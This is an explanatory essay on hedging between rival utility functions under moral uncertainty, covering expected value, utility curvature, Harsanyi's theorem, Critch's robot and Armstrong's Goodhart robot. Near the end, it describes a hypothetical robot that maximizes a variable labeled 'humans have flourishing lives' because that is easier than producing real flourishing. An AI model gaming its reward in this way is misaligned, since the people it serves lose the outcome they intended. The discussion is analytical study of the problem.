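# Hedging between rival utility functions: when uncertainty about what is valuable leads to a compromise

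## Uncertainty about values and the shape of a utility function

Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options, mostly concerns uncertainty about facts, such as whether it will rain. But an agent can have all the relevant facts and still be unsure what is worth wanting. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government considering a tax that would cut the use of oil and coal. The government's members know that the tax would make people alive now somewhat poorer and would benefit future people by slowing climate change. They do not know how much weight to give the interests of future people relative to those of present people, so they do not know whether to levy the tax.

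An agent that is unsure what is valuable can hedge, choosing so that some value comes about whichever account of value is right, or it can stake everything on one account. The better choice depends heavily on how value grows with resources, that is, on whether the hundredth unit of money, land or effort does as much good as the first.

### Weighing hypotheses by credence

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. A *value hypothesis* is a utility function that might be the right account of what is valuable. It can be an entire moral theory, such as utilitarianism, on which the best act is the one that produces the most welfare, or a narrower claim, such as that letting someone die is as bad as killing. It can also concern something other than morality, such as a person's guess about what she will want in ten years or a programmer's guess about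 which reward a machine ought to pursue.

The agent's *credence* in a value hypothesis is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it gives to that hypothesis. Credences over all the candidates add up to 1. To find the *expected value across hypotheses* of an option x, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's utility for x by the credence in that hypothesis and adds up the results:

V(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x)

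Here pᵢ is the credence in hypothesis i and uᵢ(x) is the utility of x if hypothesis i is right.

A case from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrates the formula. Someone gives 50% credence to the view that the welfare of chimpanzees has no moral value and 50% to the view that it has significant value. Option A is permissible on the first view and extremely wrong on the second, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong on both. If permissible counts as 10, slightly wrong as 9 and extremely wrong as 0 (the numbers are only an example), A and C each have an expected value of 5, and B has 9. This person should choose B, even though B is certainly not the best option.

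MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule as the default when the hypotheses share a common scale. They argue partly that nobody switches decision rules depending on whether an uncertain proposition is about biology or some other subject, so a moral proposition should not need a special rule either. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi provides a more formal argument for adding the hypotheses up.

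### Where the numbers come from

The formula's result depends on the utilities put into it, and a ranking of outcomes alone is not enough to calculate it. The umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows why. The chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose that carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4. The better choice depends on the size of the gaps between the utilities, so something has to determine those gaps.

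In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern determined utilities from preferences over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, and offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes. We then vary the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

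For the method to work, the traveller's preferences must be orderly in four ways:

- The traveller can compare any two lotteries (completeness).
- The comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity).
- For any three prospects, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity).
- Adding the same third possibility, with the same probability, to two lotteries does not reverse their order (independence).

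Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these conditions exactly when the agent can be represented as maximizing the expected value of some utility function, called a *von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function*. Independence has well-known apparent counterexamples, but the theorem remains the usual foundation for expected utility theory. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. For example, Amsterdam could have utility 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would then have 4, still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

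Only the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so its curvature has a meaning. Suppose an agent's utility for x units of some resource, up to 100, is √(x/100). Fifty units for certain have a utility of about 0.71, while a coin flip between 0 and 100 units has an expected utility of 0.5. The agent therefore takes the 50 units, and would accept any sure amount above 25 units in place of the flip. Changing the zero or unit shifts or stretches the curve but cannot straighten it. The standard treatment, which Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) set out and then criticize in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, also infers curvature from preferences. On this treatment, someone who always prefers a sure sum of money to a gamble with the same average payout must have a utility function for money that bends in this way.

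### Five shapes

A *linear* utility function adds the same amount for each further unit. Returning empty bottles for a deposit works roughly this way, since the fortieth bottle brings in as much as the first. An agent with a linear function is indifferent between 50 units for certain and the coin flip.

If a utility function is *concave*, each further unit adds less utility than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. Stefánsson and Bradley retell the philosopher Bengt Hansson's story about a man who owns a book he is fond of and would get almost nothing from a second or third copy. Money is the classic example. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper could not, even though the average payout is 10,000 for both.

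A *bounded* utility function never rises above a certain ceiling, however large the resources. For example, a lake quenches thirst no better than a full jug. Many concave functions are unbounded. The square root, for instance, rises more and more slowly but eventually passes every number. Any ordinary utility function has a highest value it can reach on a fixed budget, so a ceiling makes a practical difference only if the function comes close to it well before the budget runs out.

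With a *convex* function, each further unit adds more than the one before. Two telephones allow one connection, three allow three, and four allow six, so each new telephone adds more connections than the last. An agent with a convex function prefers the coin flip to the 50 units.

Finally, a *threshold* function stays flat until resources reach some level, then jumps. If a train ticket costs 60 units, a traveller with 59 stays at home, and one with 75 gets no further than one with 60.

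The following table gives one specimen of each shape. Every function runs from 0 with no resources to 1 with 100 units.

| Shape | Utility of x units | 25 units | 50 units | 75 units | 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x/100 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Concave | √(x/100) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Bounded, near its ceiling early | 1 − e^(−x/20), rescaled | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |
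| Convex | (x/100)² | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Threshold at 60 | 0 below 60, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Curvature, production and risk

Diminishing returns often come from the world rather than from anyone's values. A charity that hands out mosquito nets may first reach the villages along the road cheaply, then need far more money per net to reach those in the hills. A donor who values every net equally will still have a concave utility function for *money*. Conversely, a printer can produce copies of Hansson's book at a constant cost, but a second copy is of little use to someone who already has one.

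If x units of money produce an amount q(x) of some good, and v is the utility of the good, then the utility of the money is v(q(x)). Budget decisions depend on this combined function, in which the curvatures of q and v can cancel. Suppose that production has increasing returns, with q = (x/100)², while each extra unit of the good adds less value, with v = √q. The utility of money is then x/100, which is linear. Below, "linear", "concave" and similar terms describe utility as a function of resources, whatever the source of the shape. The source still affects how long the shape is likely to last. A new road into the hills would flatten the donor's curve, but cheaper printing would not make anyone want a third copy.

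Dislike of risk is another separate matter, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's method blends it into the utility function. Hansson's book owner, a professional gambler with no fear of risk, turns down a gamble between no copies and three copies because the extra copies are nearly worthless to him. Another person might value every dollar equally and refuse favourable bets because he dislikes gambling itself. The method gives both men concave functions. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a theory of practical reasoning should keep the two attitudes apart. The distinction matters here because the curved function, once it goes into the formula for V, affects how an agent divides a budget even where the results of spending are certain, and a distaste for gambling seems a poor reason for that. This makes it less convincing here than elsewhere to reply, as is common, that utility only represents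 choices and so attitudes that lead to the same choices need no separate treatment.

So far the risk has been about facts, such as how a coin lands. An agent may also dislike risk *across hypotheses*, meaning the chance that it has served the wrong account of value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, isolate this attitude with a pair of acts. The agent has credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses, and a fair coin decides the outcome:

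| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | 2 on the first hypothesis, 1 on the second | 1 on the first hypothesis, 2 on the second |
| Act b | 2 on the first hypothesis, 1 on the second | 2 on the first hypothesis, 1 on the second |

The expected value across hypotheses is 1.5 for both acts, so an agent who maximizes V is indifferent. But act a has an expected utility of 1.5 whichever hypothesis is right, while act b has 2 if the first is right and 1 if the second is. An agent averse to risk across hypotheses chooses act a. The curvature of the utility functions cannot explain that choice, because the numbers in the table are already utilities, so the agent must be using a decision rule other than maximizing V.

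### The two-project budget

One small model will serve as the running example. An agent has 100 units to divide between project A and project B. If hypothesis A is right, only project A has any value, and the agent's credence in this is 0.6. If hypothesis B is right, only project B has any value, and the credence in this is 0.4. When x units go to project A and the rest go to project B, the expected value across hypotheses is

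V(x) = 0.6 u_A(x) + 0.4 u_B(100 − x)

The model is simplified in two ways. No project serves both hypotheses, so no option corresponds to option B in the chimpanzee case. Each utility function is also scaled so that spending nothing on its project gives 0 and spending the whole budget gives 1. Giving everything to project A therefore has an expected value of 0.6, and giving everything to project B has an expected value of 0.4. The shapes of the functions affect only the expected values of the divisions in between.

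The results depend on this scaling. If every utility under hypothesis B counted double, giving the whole budget to project B would be worth 0.8, more than giving it all to project A. Philosophers disagree about how to choose a scaling. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe proposals to equalize the range or the standard deviation of each theory's values over the options. They also describe the objection that comparisons of units between theories are not well defined.

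Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a closely related model. James has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether relieving poverty or improving the lives of animals does far more good per unit of money. They observe, anecdotally, that many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. Maximizing expected value can favor a split if returns diminish under one or both hypotheses. If returns are linear under both, the whole sum goes to one cause unless the two causes tie exactly.

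An agent who gives all 100 units to project A has still given hypothesis B its full weight of 0.4 in the calculation, and it is not obvious what the agent has overlooked. To many people, though, the result looks like an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law holds that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone tries hard to improve it, as when a hospital under pressure to shorten its waiting list keeps patients off the list. The agent seems to make the same mistake by treating hypothesis A as a stand-in for value and maximizing it, with a 40% chance that the result is worth nothing. The impression is stronger when the credences are nearly equal, as they are for a robot imagined by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, where a difference of a fraction of a percentage point determines what the robot does.

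## Harsanyi's theorem and the weighted sum

An agent that worries about staking everything on hypothesis A could change the formula for V, for example by giving extra weight to any hypothesis whose utility is low instead of just adding up the utilities. The main argument against such changes comes from welfare economics, where John Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members.

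### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions about preferences between lotteries:

- Each individual's preferences meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, so individual i has a utility function uᵢ.
- The group's preferences meet the same conditions, so the group has a utility function W.
- Whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

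The lotteries have known probabilities, so nobody disagrees about how likely an outcome is. Harsanyi proved that there must then be fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

The constant b adds the same amount to the utility of every outcome, so it never affects a choice. Apart from that constant, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, even though none of the assumptions was about adding utilities.

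Pareto indifference does not require the weights to be positive. A group with only one member would satisfy it even if the group ranked all lotteries in the opposite order to that member. In a footnote, Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition, under which the group prefers a lottery that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. This condition makes every weight positive. "The Pareto condition" below includes both versions.

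### The proof

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that requires little more than multiplying probabilities. In its example, Ann and Bob will each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. On the group's scale, two bananas have utility 1 and two coconuts 0. The task is to find x, the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

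1. Consider two coin flips. In the matched flip, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the crossed flip, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both flips, so she is indifferent between them. Bob is indifferent for the same reason, and therefore so is the group.
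2. The matched flip is worth x/2 to the group, because two coconuts count as 0. The crossed flip is worth half the group's utility for "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus half its utility for "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob". Since the flips are worth the same, x is the sum of those two utilities.
3. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and otherwise a coconut. If Bob gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent too, and so is the group. Let w be the group's utility for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob". Then its utility for "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is wa.
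4. Let v be the group's utility for "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob". The same reasoning about Bob gives vs for "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".

So x = wa + vs, which is a weighted sum.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. A group that disliked seeing one member pleased and the other disappointed would prefer the matched flip, but Pareto indifference rules this out because it allows only each person's own chances to count.

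The proof also assumes that any combination of fruit is possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, and made it explicit only in 1992. Without it, the group's utility is still a weighted sum, but more than one set of weights may fit. For example, if Ann and Bob always got the same fruit and had the same tastes, moving weight from one to the other would not change the group's utility.

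### Value hypotheses in place of people

The mathematics stays the same if we replace the individuals with value hypotheses and the group with a single uncertain agent. Stefan Riedener worked this out for axiologies, which are theories of which outcomes are morally better than others. *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty* (Riedener 2015) gives the example of Red, who has a pill that can relieve either Blue's mild pain or an animal's much greater pain, but who is unsure how much animal welfare matters. One of the two acts is better on the true axiology, but Riedener asks which is better in light of Red's uncertainty. *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener 2020) argues that if every axiology and the ranking in light of uncertainty meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and that ranking also meets a Pareto condition, then it has an expected utility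 representation.

Here the Pareto condition means that an agent should be indifferent between two options if they are equally good on every hypothesis it takes seriously. This is arguably easier to accept than the original condition about people. A government may care about equality between its citizens as well as how each one fares. But if value hypotheses are complete accounts of what is valuable, a concern for equality already belongs inside one of them, and the agent has no further values to add. It might still want to be safe in case it has the wrong account of value, but pursuing this kind of safety can lead it to an option that is worse on every account.

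### A square root in the wrong place

Suppose an agent has equal credence in hypotheses A and B and wants to avoid doing very badly on either. It takes the square root of each hypothesis's utility for an outcome, adds the two roots, and ranks gambles by the average result. It has these options:

| Option | Utility on A | Utility on B | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 1 | 0 | 1 |
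| Beta | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Coin flip between Alpha and Beta | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coin flip scores 1 because the sum of the roots is 1 whichever way the coin lands. The agent therefore chooses Middle to protect itself against choosing the wrong hypothesis, even though Middle is worse on both. Middle has an expected utility of 0.45 on each hypothesis, while the flip has 0.5. No weighted sum can produce this result, because if the weights add up to 1, the flip is always worth 0.5 and Middle 0.45.

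The same problem arises even when the hypotheses do not conflict. Suppose nothing is at stake on hypothesis B, and on hypothesis A the agent can have 0.45 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 0. The square-root rule favors the certain 0.45, by 0.67 to 0.5, although the gamble is better on A and makes no difference on B. Bench-Capon (2018), in *Harsanyi vs The World*, describes a parallel case with people. A social planner who cares less about Harriet's gains as she becomes better off may judge a gamble worse overall even though it is better for her and equally good for everyone else. Bench-Capon, despite his egalitarian sympathies, finds this "very odd".

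The agent could try to repair its rule by working out the expected utilities first and taking square roots afterwards. The flip would then score √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, and beat Middle. But Alpha and Beta would still score 1 each, so the agent would be indifferent between them while preferring a coin flip to either one. This violates the independence condition, which implies that mixing two equally good options cannot produce a better one. Some rules violate independence anyway, including the bargaining rule that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine. People have also questioned independence for groups, most famously Peter Diamond, who argued that a coin flip can be fairer than either of its results.

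### The same square root inside a hypothesis

In the two-project budget, suppose that on each hypothesis, giving x units to its project has a utility of √(x/100). Dividing the budget evenly has a utility of 0.71 on both hypotheses, so V is 0.71. Giving everything to project A has a V of 0.6. An agent that maximizes the ordinary weighted sum should therefore divide the budget in some way.

The even split is also better on both hypotheses than a coin flip between the two corner choices, which has an expected utility of 0.5 on each. Middle, by contrast, was worse than the coin flip on both. The square root here applies to *resources* and describes how value grows if the hypothesis is right, whereas in the earlier example it applied to *utilities*, which already included everything that mattered on each hypothesis.

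So V is linear in utilities, but it need not be linear in resources. If an agent maximizes a weighted sum, a strict preference for dividing the budget can come only from curvature in a hypothesis's utility function or from the available options. For example, if both utility functions are linear in resources, the agent might give all 100 units to project A when there are no restrictions. If a law then limits every project to 60 units, the agent will give 60 to project A and 40 to project B. A new project that served both hypotheses could also change the choice. Giving everything to project A is worth 0.6, so spending the whole budget on the new project would be better if it had a utility of 0.7 on each hypothesis, but not if it had a utility of 0.45 on each.

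### Weights, credences and scales

Harsanyi's theorem shows that an agent must use some fixed weights, but not that the weights must equal its credences. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 could use weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and still meet all the theorem's conditions. When the utilities belong to people, a natural way to settle the weights is to add a condition of anonymity, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) do in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Under this condition it makes no difference who has which utility, so the weights must be equal. The condition doesn't suit hypotheses, because some are more probable than others. Riedener's basic theorem takes the credences as given, and a later chapter of his thesis defends an account of what they are.

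The theorem also leaves open how the utilities are scaled. Suppose an agent gives hypothesis A a weight of 0.6 and hypothesis B a weight of 0.4. It may have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and treat a unit of utility as worth the same on both. Or it may have credences of 0.75 and 0.25 and count each unit on B double, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the same ratio. The agent would make the same choice in every situation either way, because only the product of credence and scale affects what it does. An observer therefore cannot infer either one from the agent's choices alone.

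If we know the credences from some other source, we can divide the weights by them to find how the agent compares the hypotheses. Riedener presents his theorem partly as a way to understand such comparisons. Harsanyi took a similar view of comparisons between different people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that he thought a rational and impartial person must act *as if* making these comparisons, much as a rational person must act as if assigning probabilities to hypotheses. This does not tell an agent which comparison to make. In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) accepts that we need to explain what it is for a comparison across axiologies to hold. Until someone does, an agent can accept all of Harsanyi's conditions and still not know whether to fund project A or project B.

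### Theories without a utility function

Some moral theories do not seem to have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function. Under the strictest version of an absolute ban on killing, for example, doing nothing is better than a gamble that will almost certainly save thousands of people but carries any risk, however small, of killing someone. This violates continuity, because no mixture of the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as doing nothing. Other theories rank options in a circle, or judge a gamble only by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set such theories aside, which they admit is "a little awkward", and point out that their bargaining approach has the same limitation as maximizing expected value. Riedener limits his question to axiologies, leaving out duties, such as fairness, that may not depend on how good the outcomes are.

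One could represent the ban by giving killing a very large but finite negative utility. A believer in the absolute ban would reject this, because a large enough benefit could then justify a killing. But many people who strongly oppose killing think it could be justified to prevent a great enough catastrophe, and a finite number fits their view better than an absolute ban. If a theory has no utility function, Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add it to the others, but the lack of a utility function is not a reason to hedge either.

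Incomplete theories are easier to include. A theory might hold that preserving an ancient temple is neither better nor worse than building a clinic, nor exactly as good. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and extend the theorem to groups and individuals with such preferences. Riedener likewise extends his theorem to axiologies that cannot be compared precisely.

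Imprecise comparisons can make a real difference to the two-project budget. Suppose both hypotheses are linear, and all we can say about their scales is that a unit of utility on hypothesis B counts for between one and two times as much as a unit on hypothesis A. The expected values at the two extremes are:

| Division of the budget | B's units count once | B's units count double |
|---|---|---|
| All to project A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
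| 50 units to each | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All to project B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

No division is better than another on every permitted scale. An agent that counts one option as better only when every scale agrees may therefore either divide the budget or give it all to one project. Imprecision still does not justify the square-root rule, because the coin flip between Alpha and Beta remains better than Middle on every scale.

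### Whether the numbers measure goodness

Economists at first acclaimed Harsanyi's work as a breakthrough in social ethics, but Amartya Sen later criticized it as hardly relevant to the field (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2016). Sen, and later John Weymark, objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities come from preferences between gambles and may not measure how well off a person is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is only about 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Utilitarians think that total well-being is what matters, so a theorem about sums of utilities does not by itself establish utilitarianism.

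Harsanyi replied that Sen was accepting the utilitarian formula while refusing to call it utilitarian, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves gives him a better defense in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably did not refer to one precise quantity, just as it may be unclear whether a box "twice the size" of another has twice the volume or sides twice as long. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi was entitled to use von Neumann-Morgenstern utility to make the idea precise, and there was no other exact quantity for him to confuse it with. Mongin (1994) restates the theorem to cover many possible sets of individual utilities and argues that this answers at least one of Sen's major objections, though he leaves several questions of interpretation open.

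The objection matters for dividing a budget because a dislike of gambling can curve a utility function, just as diminishing value can. Suppose every life saved is equally good under hypothesis A, but one should be cautious about gambling with lives. The formula for V may then favor dividing the budget even though the hundredth life saved is as valuable as the first.

An agent that adds up lives on hypothesis A instead of utilities can also violate the Pareto condition, by being too bold instead of too cautious. Suppose it can save 45 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 100 or none, and nothing is at stake on hypothesis B. It will take the gamble, which saves 50 people on average. But if utility on hypothesis A is √(lives/100), the certain option is better, by 0.67 to 0.5. Sen and Weymark may be right that the utilities do not measure goodness, but an agent that accepts Harsanyi's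 conditions still has to add up utilities. If it dislikes the resulting split, it should probably doubt hypothesis A's caution about gambles before it changes the formula.

### Hypotheses that disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that individuals agree about probabilities, but people's values often come with beliefs about the facts. For example, someone may believe both that a god exists and that obeying this god is the most important thing in life. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem does not hold for groups whose members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities. Such a group cannot have a single set of probabilities and utilities that respects every unanimous preference unless it adopts one member's.

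*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example of how the conflict arises. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 20 from half the cake and 30 from the whole cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each expects a utility of 27 from a policy that gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, so both prefer this policy to sharing the cake equally.

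Suppose the group has its own probability for red and gives Alice and Bob a weight of 0.5 each. Whatever the cake looks like, one of them gets all of it, so the policy is worth 15 to the group, while sharing the cake is worth 20. The group therefore rejects a policy that both of its members prefer.

Critch's solution is to let the weights change as the robot learns. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Critch proves that, to follow such a policy, the robot must respond to an observation o by maximizing

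w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

The starting weights are w₁ and w₂, P₁(o) is the probability Alice gave to the observation o, and E₁[U₁ | o] is her expected utility, according to her own beliefs, after the robot observes o. Bob's terms are defined the same way. If the starting weights are 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5 and sharing it scores 10, so the robot gives her all of it.

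Fixed weights cannot achieve this. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, Bob always gets the cake. Between 1/3 and 2/3 they always share it, and above 2/3 Alice always gets it. Critch shows that every policy with fixed weights, including those at the boundaries, leaves at least one of them worse off by that person's own expectations. When Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

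A group may not have to respect Alice and Bob's agreement. They agree only because they hold opposite beliefs about the sensors, and at least one of them must be badly mistaken. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that individuals have authority over their own tastes, but their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference. On the same grounds, a single agent can often avoid the problem by using its own probabilities for the facts to calculate expected utility under every value hypothesis. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again.

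If a hypothesis combines values with factual claims, the agent can give a credence to the hypothesis as a whole. Critch's changing weights then follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If two such hypotheses start with credences of 0.5 each, and the agent observes something nine times as probable under the first as under the second, the credences become 0.9 and 0.1. Critch finds it "a bit unnatural" to treat the weights as beliefs about which utility function is correct, but he suggests that to a person who reasoned this way, the change might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

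Evidence can change these weights only if the hypotheses lead to different predictions. Two people may agree about everything a chimpanzee feels and does and still disagree about how much its welfare matters. An agent with credence 0.6 in one view and 0.4 in the other cannot expect observation to settle the question before it has to spend its budget.

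## Linear hypotheses and the all-or-nothing choice

Suppose that both hypotheses in the two-project budget are linear. If s is the share of the budget that goes to project A, a division has a utility of s on hypothesis A and 1 − s on hypothesis B. Its expected value across hypotheses is

V(s) = 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s

V always rises with s, so the agent should give everything to project A, which is worth 0.6. An even split is worth 0.5, and a proportional split, with 60 units for A and 40 for B, is worth 0.52. Moving one unit from B to A adds 0.006 and takes away 0.004. Because both hypotheses are linear, this net gain of 0.002 is the same for every unit, so the agent should keep moving units until B has none.

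With a credence of p in hypothesis A, the formula becomes V(s) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)s. The agent gives its whole budget to project A if p is above 0.5 and to project B if p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every division is worth the same. An agent whose credence falls from 0.501 to 0.499 therefore moves its whole budget. The expected value hardly changes, since an agent that funds project A when its credence should have been 0.499 loses only 0.002. But the move lowers the value from 1 to 0 if hypothesis A is true and raises it from 0 to 1 if hypothesis B is true.

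The choice looks stranger with more hypotheses. If each has its own project and all are linear, V is an average of the credences, weighted by the shares of the budget, so it can't exceed the largest credence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.109 in one hypothesis and 0.099 in each of nine others. It should give the whole budget to the first hypothesis's project, despite an 89% chance of wasting the money. Dividing the budget equally would guarantee a tenth of the possible value, but the agent gives that up to raise the expected value from 0.1 to 0.109.

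The projects do not have to be worthless on the rival hypotheses for this to happen. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who is giving away her fortune and can't decide between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good if it goes to deworming, and 40% credence in a theory on which the soup kitchens do five times as much. If d percent of the money goes to deworming, the expected value is

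0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Jane should give everything to deworming, which is worth 340, rather than choose a proportional split, which is worth 308. Kaczmarek and his co-authors think she should choose the proportional split anyway, and they count the calculation against the rule of maximizing expected value.

An agent with linear hypotheses should not simply act on the most probable one, because which one is most probable can depend on how the hypotheses are divided. Suppose we split hypothesis A into two versions that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the budget, and give each a credence of 0.3. Hypothesis B, at 0.4, is now the most probable, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. V stays the same, because both versions favor project A and their credences add up. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this dependence on how one counts theories as a standard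 objection to following a favorite theory.

### Armstrong's robot

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square left or right, or stay put. It has a credence of 50.1% that the correct reward function is U_L, which gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and 49.9% that it is U_R, which gives 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot can't find out more. To maximize expected reward, it must go to the left square and stay there forever, for an expected average of 0.501 a turn.

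Armstrong admits that this feels wrong, since a tiny difference in probability makes U_R irrelevant. It looks like a case of Goodhart's law. He argues, though, that even someone who cared only about U_R could endorse the robot's policy *ex ante*, before knowing which function the robot will find more probable. Suppose we ask such a person which rule the robot should follow, and explain the situation:

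- The two reward functions are mutually exclusive, so whenever one gives a reward, the other gives zero.
- The robot has no way to learn which function is correct.
- U_R is as likely to be the more probable function as the less probable one.
- Both functions are equally easy to maximize. (Armstrong's question leaves this out, but his argument relies on it.)

If the robot goes to the end where the more probable function gives a reward, U_R has an even chance of yielding 1 or 0 a turn, for an average of 0.5. If the robot walks back and forth instead, it spends half its turns on the center square, where neither function gives a reward, and U_R yields an average of 0.25 a turn. The person should therefore want the robot to commit to one end. They will wish it had gone right, or had at least taken turns, only after learning that U_R has a probability of 49.9%.

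The robot example depends heavily on walking time. An agent can divide the two-project budget without loss, and an even split would give each hypothesis 0.5 for certain. Someone who cared only about hypothesis B would then be indifferent ex ante between the even split and an all-or-nothing choice. Armstrong also points out that the robot could just as well follow the *less* probable function, or pick one at random, because U_R has an even chance under each of these rules. So the ex ante argument rebuts the complaint that the robot treats U_R unfairly, but it gives no reason to go left instead of right. That reason has to come from the credences. If the functions that robots give 50.1% credence turn out to be correct 50.1% of the time, then robots that follow them will serve the correct function slightly more often.

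### Where the ex ante argument fails

The right reward function may be much harder to maximize than its rivals. Armstrong contrasts giving people flourishing lives with increasing a variable labeled "humans have flourishing lives". Suppose a robot has a credence of 0.9 in the first goal, which yields 1 unit of reward a turn, and a credence of 0.1 in the second, which yields 10. The expected rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the robot increases the variable. A long list of candidates makes the problem worse, because some will happen to be easy to satisfy. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win the auction.

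Armstrong's remedy is to rescale all the reward functions so that none dominates merely because its numbers are large. He thinks this removes the problem, though every standard method of rescaling introduces small distortions. Rescaling can also discard useful information. If a unit of reward means the same on both functions, and one is ten times easier to serve, that is a good reason to serve it, but rescaling removes that reason. Someone who cared only about U_R could even accept a rule of serving the easier function, as long as U_R was as likely as its rival to be the easier one. Armstrong worries, however, that the right function will usually be the harder one.

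*No learning.* Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Armstrong's post, objected that the robot can't learn anything about the true reward. If it could, he wrote, it would almost always do worse by settling on the most likely reward or the expected reward and maximizing that. Armstrong agreed. In the two-project budget example, if the agent could pay 5 units to find out which hypothesis is right, it could give the other 95 to the right project, raising its expected value from 0.6 to 0.95. It should be willing to pay up to 40 units for that information.

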